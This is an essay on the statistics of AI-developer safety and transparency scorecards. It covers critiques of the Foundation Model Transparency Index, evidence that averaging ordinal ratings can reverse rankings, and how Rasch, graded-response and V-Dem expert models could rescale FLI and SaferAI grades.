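Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the index rewards paperwork over openness. They wrote for EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, and acknowledged that they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models the index graded. They said that, for researchers, transparency mainly means releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data, so that others can check the developer's claims. The index gives 3 of its 100 points for those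 releases and many for matters such as usage policies and their enforcement, which make sense for a commercial service but not for a research project that gives its model away.

In correspondence that the critics quote, the index team had replied to part of this, saying that developers that release their weights score on six questions, not just one. Lambert and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. This is a good answer, because points that a closed model can also earn do not reward openness, whatever the questions are about.

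Two developers with equal totals can score very differently when the questions are reweighted. In a hypothetical case, each has 48 points, but one has all three points for weights and data and the other has none. If those three questions counted for 30% of the total instead of 3%, and the other 97 shared the rest equally, the open developer would score 62% and the closed one 35%. The yes/no answers give no basis for choosing between 3% and 30%.

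The critics' point about overlapping questions bears more directly on ordinal scales. The index asks separately whether outsiders can query the training data and whether they have direct access to it. Lambert and colleagues regard such pairs as levels of a single question. If so, the index has an ordinal scale with three levels (no access, queries only, direct access), and adding up the yeses codes them as 0, 1 and 2. This still assumes equal steps between the levels, but the assumption is harder to see. The split also gives data access twice the weight it would have as one question.

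They also objected to the single average because it "compresses a complex picture into a single leaderboard", and they published a corrected scoring that gives BLOOM-Z 85%. I would not rely on that figure, since it comes from people connected with the model. Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that a broader reason for the critique was that the index compared open and closed models directly, although outsiders can't verify most of what the makers of closed models say.

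The charge that the index is biased against open models is harder to assess. Stanford CRFM, which produces the index, reported that two of the three open models, including BLOOM-Z, scored at least as high as the best closed one. The critics replied that if open models lead even under rules that favour closed ones, the real gap must be enormous. Both statements can be true, because a biased set of weights can shrink a lead without reversing it, just as SaferAI's coding changes OpenAI's lead in risk identification.

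*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) discloses its decisions on which questions to include and how to weight and score them. That openness made the critique possible. FLI offers nothing comparable, because it leaves the weighting of items to the private judgment of its experts. But disclosing the weights does not make them right. Lambert and colleagues predicted that companies with enough staff would win by writing documents to match the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies which prepare their own transparency reports score above the mean. This fits the prediction, but an index that measured disclosure accurately would find the same thing. The same edition puts developers of open models above the mean, and gives IBM 95 points and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Reweighting a few questions could not close that 81-point gap, but it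 could easily change which developer ranks first among those with similar totals.

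## Simulations and survey data on treating ordered categories as numbers

The recalculated rankings assigned different numbers to the letters, but each letter still stood for a single amount. In practice a grade covers a range, so a C can mean anything from barely a C to almost a C+. Psychologists and economists have studied how this affects averages, mostly with surveys in which many people rate their own happiness or their agreement with a statement. They have found some cases where the order of the averages reverses, along with direct evidence on how uneven the steps of a rating scale tend to be.

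### Equal opinions, unequal averages

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mention Likert scales, which are ratings such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal ratings treated them as plain numbers. The lecture slides *Ordinal Models* give the count as 68 articles. Liddell and Kruschke also showed that this practice can lead researchers to find a difference that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or get its direction wrong.

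A small example shows how all three arise. Suppose there are many raters, and each rater's opinion of a developer is a point on a continuous line. A rater gives an F if the opinion is below 0, a D from 0 to 1, a C from 1 to 2, a B from 2 to 3, and an A above 3. For each developer, the opinions follow a bell curve, and the grades are averaged by counting F as 0, D as 1, C as 2, B as 3, and A as 4.

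| Developer | Mean opinion | Spread (standard deviation) | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1.03 |
| R | -0.2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| S | -0.7 | 2 | 0.68 |

The raters think equally well of P and Q on average, but Q gets a higher grade than P. R also gets a higher grade than P, even though the raters think less of R. S gets the same grade as P, even though they think much less of S.

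Raters mostly agree about P but disagree about the other three developers. As opinions spread out, some rise into the C and B range and raise the average. Others fall further below 0, but they were already an F, so they don't lower it. Near the top of the scale, the reverse happens and disagreement lowers the average. Boundaries that are closer together on one side of the typical opinion have a similar effect anywhere on the scale.

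Average grades can put two bell curves in the wrong order only if their spreads differ. When the spreads are the same, the curve with the higher mean has a larger share above every boundary, and so a higher average grade. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings "does not solve or even ameliorate" the problem, so we can't assume that averaging a scorecard's six domains will cancel the error.

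Liddell and Kruschke also reanalysed film ratings. For one pair of films, treating the ratings as numbers put one film clearly ahead, while an ordered-probit model, which estimates the boundaries between rating categories, put the other clearly ahead. In a blog post, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), Kruschke gave both analyses the same structure, so they differed only in how they treated the ratings. The ordered-probit model fitted the data much better. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on such models for psychologists.

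### Small differences and small panels

People who build language systems have long asked human raters to score the output. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested how often such evaluations would notice a real difference between two systems. They first fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of machine-written text, to learn how much raters and texts vary. They then simulated 100 experiments for each combination of these conditions:

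- 3 or 10 raters per text;
- 50, 100 or 500 texts per system;
- low, typical or high variation among raters and texts;
- a true difference of between a quarter and the whole of the distance between neighbouring boundaries.

The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the numerical model in every condition, especially when the difference was small and the variation high. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the numerical model did with 100. The text generators used in the study are obsolete, but the result depends on how much raters disagree and how close the systems are, so it should still apply to newer systems when both are similar.

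However, Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from an ordinal model, so the assumptions of the ordinal analysis were bound to match the data. They had criticised an earlier simulation by Card and colleagues for generating interval data and then analysing them as interval data.

Robitzsch (2020), in *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables*, argues that no simulation can settle whether to treat ratings as numbers or as ordered categories, because whoever designs it decides which model is true. He sketches a simulation in which the numerical method gives correct answers and the ordinal one is biased. The usual ordinal model assumes that the ratings reflect an underlying normal distribution, which he thinks is probably wrong about as often as the numerical method's assumption of equal steps. The ordinal model infers the distances between categories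 from how often raters use each one, and Robitzsch calls these distances "equally implausible".

His defence covers less than his title does, because it concerns only factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many items by a few hidden traits. He makes the claim for items with three to six categories, but not for yes/no items. He also asks for standard errors that don't depend on a bell curve, and warns that missing ratings can bias the results unless they are missing completely at random, meaning the gaps are unrelated to any of the ratings, given or missing. FLI would have trouble meeting that condition, because its experts skip the domains outside their expertise. Norman defended ordinary statistical tests for Likert ratings in 2010, but a sound test on the numbers supports only a conclusion about the numbers, as Mayo-Wilson's example of the employee survey showed.

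Simulations can show that an error is possible and what conditions would produce it, but Robitzsch is right that they cannot show which model describes real raters. Economists who study happiness have done the most to test, with data, whether real scales are uneven enough to matter.

### Can any comparison of happiness be reversed?

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that surveys can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average. They tested nine prominent findings and reversed all of them.

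One of the nine comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave poor families housing vouchers. Some families could use theirs only in areas with little poverty. Bond and Lang (2018), the empirical appendix to the article, reproduces the answers:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28.8% | 47.0% | 24.2% |
| Families that moved with a voucher | 17.4% | 56.4% | 26.2% |

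The movers' answers stochastically dominate the control group's, so the movers have the higher average whatever numbers are assigned to the three answers, as long as the numbers preserve their order. Bond and Lang still reverse the result, because "very happy" covers a range of happiness and the very happy people in the control group could be far happier than the very happy movers.

Their method starts by fitting a bell curve to each group. The control group has the lower mean (0.44 against 0.60) but the wider spread (0.79 against 0.63), so above the 83rd percentile it is the happier of the two. They then stretch the top of the scale by replacing each person's happiness h with e^(ch), where a larger c stretches it more. A group with mean μ and standard deviation σ now averages e^(cμ + c²σ²/2). Spread raises this average, and two groups tie when

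c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

For the vouchers c is 1.33, and above that value the control group is happier. At that value, the stretched distributions are less lopsided than the US income distribution. Bond and Lang plausibly suggest that moving helped most people, but that a few had been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and could not replace what they lost.

Stretching the top or the bottom of the scale can reverse the order of any two groups unless their spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang ranked 59 countries once with each kind of stretching, using about as much skew as in the distribution of American wealth. Nigeria came first in one ranking and last in the other, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.19. But Uzbekistan stayed in the top eight, and Iraq stayed in the bottom ten.

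Some reversals need much less stretching of the scale than others. Single men overtake married men in average happiness at a c of only 0.32. Disabled people overtake non-disabled people only if happiness is far more skewed than wealth, and Bond and Lang readily accept that disability lowers average happiness on a broad range of scales.

Comparing two groups' average happiness without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution requires data that meet a strict condition. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest, nobody in the other group can choose the highest, and the happier group's share at the top must be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle. The data behind all nine findings fail this condition. Bond and Lang wrote in an earlier version of their paper that, with large samples, the distributions "(almost) always cross".

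Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, distinguish changing the numbers assigned to answers from making assumptions about differences among people who gave the same answer. Bond and Lang combine the two. Kaiser and Vendrik call reversals that need such assumptions "highly speculative".

Their own example is American happiness from 1973 to 2006. As income per person grew, the share of "very happy" people fell, and so did the share of "not too happy" people. Average happiness declined slightly when the answers were coded 1, 2 and 3, but it rises if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Recoding can reverse the trend only because people moved toward the middle from both ends. If people shift in the same direction at every boundary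 between categories, no recoding can reverse the change, which is the dominance result again. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables they examined.

### How uneven people's scales are

A ratio of 2.11 may or may not be far-fetched, and longer scales have many ratios to judge at once. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, reduce the unevenness of a coding to one number, the cost C:

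C = (standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring categories) / (largest standard deviation possible).

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the entire scale. FLI's coding, with its long step from F to D-, has a C of 0.09, and SaferAI's seven values have a C of 0.17.

To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The respondents then placed sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the corrections for inattention and low effort. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and few had a C above 0.5.

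Three other methods mostly gave values from 0.12 to 0.17. In one, people rated their own height on a scale and then reported it in ordinary units, so researchers could compare the gaps between categories with real differences in height. The values agree fairly well given how different the methods are, and they make it hard to defend extreme recodings, such as a single giant step, as descriptions of ordinary raters.

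Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and searched for the least uneven recoding that would overturn each one. The first row of this table covers all the estimates, and the other two cover only those that the papers' conclusions depend on.

| Change | With a C in the range of 0.15 to 0.20 | Under any order-preserving recoding |
|---|---|---|
| The effect changes sign | 25% | 60% |
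| A statistically significant effect loses significance | 15% | 24% |
| An insignificant effect gains significance | 30% | 60% |

Almost none of the conclusions that were significant at the 5% level changed sign within the realistic range, but about 85% of those that only just passed that level lost significance. Of those significant at the 0.1% level, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any recoding. These figures are more reassuring about strong results than an earlier version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), which called statistical inference unreliable in general.

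Estimated effect sizes can change substantially when the steps between categories are not assumed to be equal. In a Gallup dataset of 1.2 million Americans, equal steps imply that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps can be unequal, with a C of up to 0.20, the estimate ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, since no recoding makes the effect of unemployment positive.

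The shares in the table describe the worst case, because an effect counts as reversed if at least one recoding within the limit reverses it, even if most recodings with the same C do not. The figures also leave out differences within a category. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider that a minor problem because they got nearly the same results when they measured life satisfaction on a continuous scale, but a scale with three answers hides more of these differences than a scale with eleven.

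### From thousands of respondents to seven experts

Much of this evidence concerns sampling, which works differently in a scorecard. FLI wants to compare only the nine developers it grades, not draw conclusions about a larger population. It also has far fewer ratings, since seven experts grading six domains could give each developer at most 42 grades, while the smallest design in Howcroft and Rieser's simulation had 150 ratings per system. SaferAI publishes one agreed score per criterion, so there is no spread among raters to analyse.

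Individual habits also affect a small panel more than a large survey. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people's departures from equal steps were largely idiosyncratic, so many of them cancel out in a survey of thousands. A panel of seven experts can't rely on this, so if one of them treats the step from D to C as enormous, that habit directly affects the result.

The cost measure does carry over, because it needs only the grades and their weights. For each boundary between neighbouring categories, take the share of one developer's grades above it minus the other's share. If these differences have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and the scale has K categories, the smallest C that erases the lead is

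C = m / (s√(K − 2)),

as long as the recoding that produces it keeps every gap positive. A lead is therefore hard to erase when it is large and about the same at every boundary.

In SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI leads Anthropic on risk identification by 3.1 points when the seven levels are equally spaced. The recoding that erases this lead has a C of 0.13, so it is less uneven than the average survey respondent's spacing. It replaces SaferAI's values with 0, 18, 42, 55, 64, 82 and 100, which makes the low steps wide and the middle ones narrow, the reverse of SaferAI's. C does not reflect this difference, because Kaiser and Lepinteur had no evidence on which steps people stretch and chose to treat all shapes alike. An ordinary amount of unevenness could therefore erase OpenAI's lead, but only in a shape that SaferAI's raters would probably reject.

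FLI's ranking of July 2026 passes this test because no recoding of its letters reverses any pair. Bond and Lang's objection is harder to meet, because each letter may cover a range of unknown width. Their strict condition requires that, when each developer's grades are sorted from best to worst, one developer has the better letter at every position. Of the 36 pairs, 19 meet it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each ahead of all six lower developers, and Anthropic is ahead of Google DeepMind. Developers can meet the condition when each has only a handful of grades, but the happiness surveys failed it because their thousands of respondents used nearly every answer.

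Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fails only because both have a D+ as their worst grade. To overturn that lead, a D+ would have to cover a wider range than B, B- and C+ combined, which is hard to believe.

The order of the bottom six is more doubtful, because each of them has at least one F and an F has no lower limit. An expert who considers a developer's plans reckless gives the same grade as one who thinks they just miss a D-. A developer that divides the panel can therefore finish ahead of one that all the experts consider slightly below passing, as Q finished ahead of P. Mistral's unrounded scores imply that at least one expert gave it a passing grade in a domain where the table shows an F, and no other expert could have offset that by grading it lower than an F.

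## Rasch and item response models of graded items

An analyst can try to estimate the distances between grades instead of fixing them in advance. Makers of school and psychological tests do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models. The models assume that each test-taker has a position on an unobserved scale, called a latent trait, such as arithmetic ability, and that a higher position makes a good result on each item more likely. On a safety scorecard, the developers are the test-takers, and each domain or criterion is an item. Fitting a model to all the grades estimates each developer's position and the points on the scale that separate one grade from the next.

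Supporters of some of these models say that the positions form an interval scale, which would justify taking averages and differences in a way that ordinal grades do not, but others dispute this. The models provide stronger support for rankings, because the simplest of them put developers in the same order as a count of grade steps.

### Five models

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest model in 1960, for items with a yes/no answer. A developer has a position θ, an item has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a yes is

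P(yes) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

A developer whose position equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of a yes. Each unit further up the scale, called a logit, multiplies the odds of a yes by e, about 2.7.

Letter grades need several boundaries. Andrich (1978), in *A rating formulation for ordered response categories*, gave each step between neighbouring grades its own threshold. Pₖ is the chance of grade k, and the model compares it with the chance of the grade just below:

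log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − τₖ.

All items share the thresholds τₖ in this rating scale model, and an item's difficulty δ moves the whole set up or down. The step from D to C is therefore as large, relative to the other steps, in governance as in existential safety. Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, dropped that restriction and let every item have thresholds of its own, and even its own number of grades:

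log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δᵢₖ, where i is the item.

Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, had already divided the grades differently. The graded response model compares all the grades from k upward with all the grades below k:

P(grade k or higher) = e^(α(θ − bₖ)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − bₖ))).

The chance of exactly a C is the chance of a C or higher minus the chance of a C+ or higher. The extra number α, the item's discrimination, describes how sharply the item separates developers with high positions from those with low ones. The ordered-probit model that Liddell and Kruschke used for film ratings works the same way, with a bell curve in place of this formula.

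The last of the five models is the many-facet model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. It extends Andrich's model with a term η for the severity of the rater:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − η − τₖ.

Examiners who mark essays and spoken interviews use the many-facet Rasch model because a candidate with a lenient marker would otherwise get a higher score for the same work (Council of Europe, *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, 2009).

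### A worked example

To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses e^θ as the developer's strength and converts the thresholds to strengths in the same way. An item has three grades (fail, fair and good) and two thresholds, with strengths of 1 and 4. For a developer of strength 2, the odds of fair against fail are 2/1, or 2, and the odds of good against fair are 2/4, or 1/2. The probabilities of fail, fair and good are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, or 25%, 50% and 25%.

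Linacre, in *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*, defines an item's difficulty as the position where the highest and lowest grades are equally likely. This item's difficulty is therefore a strength of 2.

Now add a stronger developer, and a severe rater who halves all the odds:

| Developer's strength | Rater | Fail | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neutral | 25% | 50% | 25% |
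| 2 | Severe | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| 4 | Neutral | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | Severe | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The first and last rows are identical, so if the severe rater grades only the stronger developer and the neutral rater only the weaker one, no amount of data will show that the two developers differ. The model can correct for severity only if the raters grade some of the same developers.

An analyst has to estimate strengths from grades. Suppose a neutral rater grades a developer of strength S on two items like this one. On each item, the probabilities of fail, fair and good are in the proportions 1 : S : S²/4. The probability of two fairs is then proportional to S × S, and that of a good on the first item and a fail on the second is proportional to S²/4 × 1. The first result is four times as likely as the second from any particular rater, whether S is 2, 4 or 100. The estimate of S therefore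 depends only on the total number of steps above fail, which is two for both results, and the best estimate in both cases is 2.

### Why the total decides the order

The same thing happens with any number of items in the models of Rasch, Andrich and Masters. If the grades are numbered from 0 upward, each grade's number is how many steps it lies above the lowest. Each step a developer has climbed multiplies the probability of its grades by e^θ and by a number that depends only on that step's threshold. The probability of a set of grades that adds up to t steps therefore contains e^(tθ). The only other part that involves θ is the divisor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is the same for every possible set of grades.

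The grades therefore affect the estimate of θ only through their total, t. Statisticians call such a total sufficient. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) write in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* that one can then "ignore which items a person succeeded or failed". A developer's most likely position is the θ at which the model's expected total equals t. The expected total rises with θ, so a developer with a higher total always gets a higher position.

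The Rasch model changes the spacing between scores. With ten equally hard yes/no items, a developer's position relative to the items is the logarithm of its yeses divided by its noes. Going from five yeses to six raises the position by 0.41 logits, while going from eight to nine raises it by 0.81. A developer with ten yeses has no finite position, because no item was hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

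These totals count steps, so they use the equally spaced coding 0, 1, 2 and so on. Andrich showed that this scoring is justified when the discriminations at the thresholds are equal, even if the distances between the thresholds are not. In the Rasch family, a step adds 1 to the total whether it covers a long or a short stretch of the trait.

FLI's coding, with its long step from F to D-, doesn't fit this pattern, but this doesn't change the developers' order for the July 2026 letters. Counting steps gives Anthropic 40, OpenAI 32, Google DeepMind 29 and Meta 14, and the rest range from 8 for Alibaba Cloud to 1 for Mistral. In December 2025, xAI and Z.ai each had 12 steps, so all three Rasch models would give them the same position.

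### Models that can change the order

If items differ in discrimination (α), each step counts in proportion to its item's α. Suppose three yes/no items have discriminations of 1, 1 and 3. A developer that passes only the third has a weighted total of 3 and ranks above one that passes the other two, whose total is 2. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of how safely language models respond to test prompts, rejects Rasch's model because the prompts vary substantially in how sharply they separate safer models from less safe ones. Safety domains may well vary in the same way.

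When a scorecard's discriminations are estimated, its domain weights are estimated from the data. The domains that agree best with the others get more weight, and these need not be the most important ones. If Existential Safety were poorly related to the other five domains, its estimated weight would be small, however important it was. Followers of Rasch would usually keep the weights equal and drop an item that fits badly, which is no better for a publisher who considers the item essential.

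In Samejima's model, the value of a step also depends on the developer. Each grade pulls the developer's estimated position up or down, and the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. The value of a step up is the difference between the pulls of two neighbouring grades, which equals α times the chance that the developer would get one of those two grades. Steps between likely grades therefore count for more than steps between unlikely ones.

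This breaks the tie between xAI and Z.ai. Apart from the grades they share, xAI has a C and an F, and Z.ai has a C- and a D-. Of the two companies' 12 grades, four are F or D-, and two are C- or C. If the thresholds match those frequencies and are the same in every domain, the step from F to D- counts for more than the step from C- to C, and Z.ai leads. So for this pair, an analyst who uses a statistical model still chooses how much each step is worth by picking the model. The advantage is that with enough grades, the analyst could test which model fits better.

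In 31 pairs of developers in FLI's July index, one developer's grades are at least as high as the other's in every domain and higher in at least one. None of these models can reverse the order of those pairs, because a higher grade in any domain always counts in a developer's favour.

Rater severity can change the developers' ranking only if some raters skip some developers. If a harsh expert skips Mistral, for example, Mistral's average is too high relative to the others, and the many-facet Rasch model corrects it.

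Comparing domains is harder because the model contains only the sum of an item's difficulty and a rater's severity. A hard domain therefore can't be distinguished from a harsh group of experts unless some experts grade more than one domain. The four experts who served on all three of FLI's most recent panels could similarly link the editions.

The correction has limits even when raters overlap. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes every rater, harsh or lenient, is more likely to pass a better candidate than a worse one. An expert who rewards published documents and an expert who distrusts them may rank developers in different orders, which a severity term can't correct for. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the model also treats raters as independent.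 It therefore can't estimate severity from SaferAI's jointly agreed scores.

### Whether the positions form an interval scale

The argument that Rasch models produce interval scales comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It shows how two attributes can be measured even if only the order of their combined effects is known. In a table with developers as rows and items as columns, each cell might hold the chance that the developer passes the item. Luce and Tukey proved that if the order of the cells meets certain conditions, the developers' positions and the items' difficulties both have interval scales, and the differences between positions and difficulties reproduce the order of the cells.

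The best-known condition, double cancellation, involves three developers and three items. Suppose A is at least as likely to pass item 2 as B is to pass item 1, and B is at least as likely to pass item 3 as C is to pass item 2. Then A must be at least as likely to pass item 3 as C is to pass item 1. The condition follows if the chances depend on position minus difficulty:

1. θ_A − δ₂ ≥ θ_B − δ₁
2. θ_B − δ₃ ≥ θ_C − δ₂
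3. Adding the two and cancelling θ_B and δ₂ gives θ_A − δ₃ ≥ θ_C − δ₁.

In 1979, Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued that Rasch's model is conjoint measurement with probabilities in the cells. If the model is true, the probabilities meet the conditions for conjoint measurement. Ordered answers would then be enough to produce an interval scale.

Joel Michell, who doubts that mental attributes are quantities, raised an objection he calls the Rasch paradox. If the answers contained no randomness, every developer would pass all the items below its position and fail all those above it. The answers would then show which items each developer is ahead of, but not how far ahead. So the model yields distances only if the answers contain error, even though removing error should improve a measurement.

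Psychometricians including Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten have defended the Rasch model's link with conjoint measurement. Their defence depends on treating response probabilities as part of what the theory describes, rather than as noise around a perfect answer. Similarly, in chess ratings, how often the weaker player wins shows how far apart two players are. If the better player always won, the results would establish only their order.

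That answers the charge of paradox fairly well, but it also shows that the distances depend on how consistent the raters are. The difference between two chess ratings measures how reliably one player beats the other, which is what chess players want to know. On a scorecard, much of the randomness comes from the raters, so the distance between two developers, like the Elo points in CVSS, measures how reliably raters would put one above the other. If the panel read the evidence more carefully and made fewer random errors, the distances would grow even though no developer had become safer.

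The choice of logarithms is also a convention. In the worked example, developers of strength 1, 2 and 4 are equally spaced on the θ scale, since each is twice as strong as the one before. On the strength scale, the second gap is twice the first. Both scales give every grade the same probability, so no data could be evidence for one over the other. Conjoint measurement gets a unique interval scale by requiring position and difficulty to combine by subtraction. If they combine by division, as the strengths do, the same probabilities support the strength scale.

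Samejima acknowledged from the start that the unit and origin of the latent scale are arbitrary. As a remedy, Samejima suggested relating the trait to an important outside variable and choosing the scale that makes the relation a straight line. For developers, that variable might be the rate at which their models cause serious harm.

### The defence of plain totals

If the distances remain doubtful, the order may be the most useful thing these models provide. Sijtsma and colleagues argue that plain totals provide it almost as well, and they extend the argument far beyond Rasch's model. For yes/no items, they need only three assumptions: there is one trait, a higher position on it never makes a yes less likely, and the answers are unrelated to each other once the position is known. People with a higher total then have a higher position on average, and a larger share of them exceed any given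 point on the scale. This result doesn't require estimating the trait or knowing the exact shape of the curves.

Sijtsma and colleagues also used a simulation to compare the total score with an estimated position. They generated answers from a model with unequal discriminations, so they knew the true positions, and repeated each design 100 times. In many designs the total correlated more closely with the true position than the estimate did, and the estimate was never better by a wide margin. The estimate relies on discriminations and difficulties that must also be estimated from the data, and with a small sample the errors in those can outweigh the accuracy gained by including them.

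McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it applies to most real questionnaires. With more than two answer categories, the ordering is usually only approximate. It gets less accurate with fewer items and more categories, and it quickly fails when the items measure several traits. FLI's index has only six domains and 13 possible letter grades, both of which make the ordering less accurate. McNeish adds that the result applies to averages. Even when it holds exactly, a developer with a total of 8 could have a lower position on the underlying trait than one with a total of 7.

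McNeish's larger worry is that researchers will take the defence as permission to add up answers without checking anything. Robert Mislevy, the other critic, traced the appeal of totals to an intuition about quantity that people share to some extent with "apes, frogs, and guppies". In a rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom agreed that in many cases an analyst should first show that an item response model fits. They also conceded that such models usually fail serious tests of their assumptions. They still prefer totals for reporting results, partly because people who receive a score would object to weights that were chosen by a statistical procedure and could not be announced before the test. Companies ranked low on a scorecard would very likely make the same objection.

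Sijtsma and colleagues also describe a use for total scores that doesn't assume a latent trait. Sleeplessness can cause fatigue, and fatigue can cause poor concentration, so the symptoms of depression may occur together because they affect each other rather than because they share a cause. The researchers simulated 500 networks, each with ten parts that affect each other, and found that the total tracked a network's overall state well. Safety practices may be linked in the same way, for example if a company that hires a risk officer starts internal audits as a result. The total is then an index, like a stock market index, that summarises the company's practices without measuring a hidden amount of safety.

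### How V-Dem models its experts

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) faces nearly the same problem as FLI. It asks experts to rate countries on ordinal scales, for example from 0 to 4 on freedom from political killings, where 2 means "somewhat respected" and 3 means "mostly respected". About five experts rate each country for each year, and the project has used more than 4,200 experts. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) warn in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly,'" meaning that two experts may rate the same conditions differently.

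The model works much like Samejima's, with raters in the role of items. Each expert perceives the country's true position with some error and picks a category according to personal thresholds:

P(category k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ).

Here z is the country's position, the τs are the expert's own thresholds, σ is the typical size of the expert's errors, and F is the cumulative bell curve. Separate thresholds are more flexible than a single severity term, because an expert can be strict about the top category and lenient about the bottom one. Experts who make smaller errors have more weight.

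The thresholds are comparable between countries only if some experts rate more than one. V-Dem has three ways of arranging that:

- bridge coders rate a second country over a long period;
- lateral coders rate several other countries for a single year;
- anchoring vignettes describe invented countries, which every expert can rate without special knowledge.

V-Dem wrote each vignette to fall near a boundary between two categories, so that an expert's ratings show where that expert draws the boundary. In 2018, it replaced the vignettes that experts had put in inconsistent orders, about a fifth of the total.

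These links are still too sparse. When Pemstein and colleagues began with the usual assumption that every country is near the average unless there is evidence otherwise, the estimates for northern European countries with nearly perfect ratings moved toward the middle. The Netherlands' estimate fell in 2013 and 2014, the same years in which all its raters agreed that it had no political killings. V-Dem now starts from each country's average rating, weighted by the experts' confidence, and the model then adjusts it. This starting point has the same weight as one expert with a discrimination of 1, so with five such experts it still supplies a sixth of the estimate. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out remaining problems in comparing countries.

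V-Dem also found that experts' standards depend on what they are used to. Experts on the years before 1900 tended to rate the same years higher than experts on the modern period did, probably because most of the countries they study were less free. New recruits who had rated only recent decades posed a similar problem, so V-Dem now asks them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. With little extra work, FLI could similarly ask each new panel member to regrade part of an earlier edition. It could also include the same page of evidence about an invented developer in every edition to check whether the panel's standards had risen.

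V-Dem's *Methodology* describes the model's output as interval-level. That description depends on the assumption that experts' errors follow a bell curve of the same width along the whole scale, which fixes the unit by convention. V-Dem also translates this output back to the original 0-to-4 scale, but Pemstein and colleagues warn that the distance from 1.0 to 1.5 on that scale is not necessarily the same as the distance from 1.5 to 2.0.

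### Correcting the grade point average

FLI took its coding from the American grade point average, which statisticians have been trying to fix for decades. They object that students choose their own courses, so a student who takes leniently graded ones gets a higher average for the same ability. Johnson (1997), in *An alternative to traditional GPA for evaluating student performance*, proposed ranking students at Duke University with a latent trait model instead of by their average. UW–Madison's *Making a New Grade* reports that in a study at Duke, students at the top and bottom of the class mostly stayed near their old ranks, but some in the middle moved a great deal.

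The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill rejected the index, and Duke rejected a variant of it in 1999, Inside Higher Ed reported. Evidence on whether such corrections work is mixed. Tomkin, West and Herman (2018) used ten years of grades from a large university to estimate how each student would have done in every course, in *An improved grade point average, with applications to CS undergraduate education analytics*. An average based on these estimates predicted grades in individual courses better than the ordinary average did. But at Carnegie Mellon University, Caulkins, Larkey and Wei (1996) found that an average adjusted by a different method agreed more closely with students' school grades and admission test scores than either the raw average or one adjusted with item response theory.

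FLI has much less need to correct for item difficulty, because it grades all nine developers on the same six domains. The correction would be more useful for the AI Pluralism Index, where the available evidence covers different items for different developers. Averaging only the items with evidence favours a developer whose missing items are hard. A latent trait model could adjust for the items' difficulty, but not if developers withhold evidence on the items where they would score badly.

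### Nine developers are very few

Nobody appears to have published an item response model of a scorecard of AI developers. The likely reason is the number of developers.

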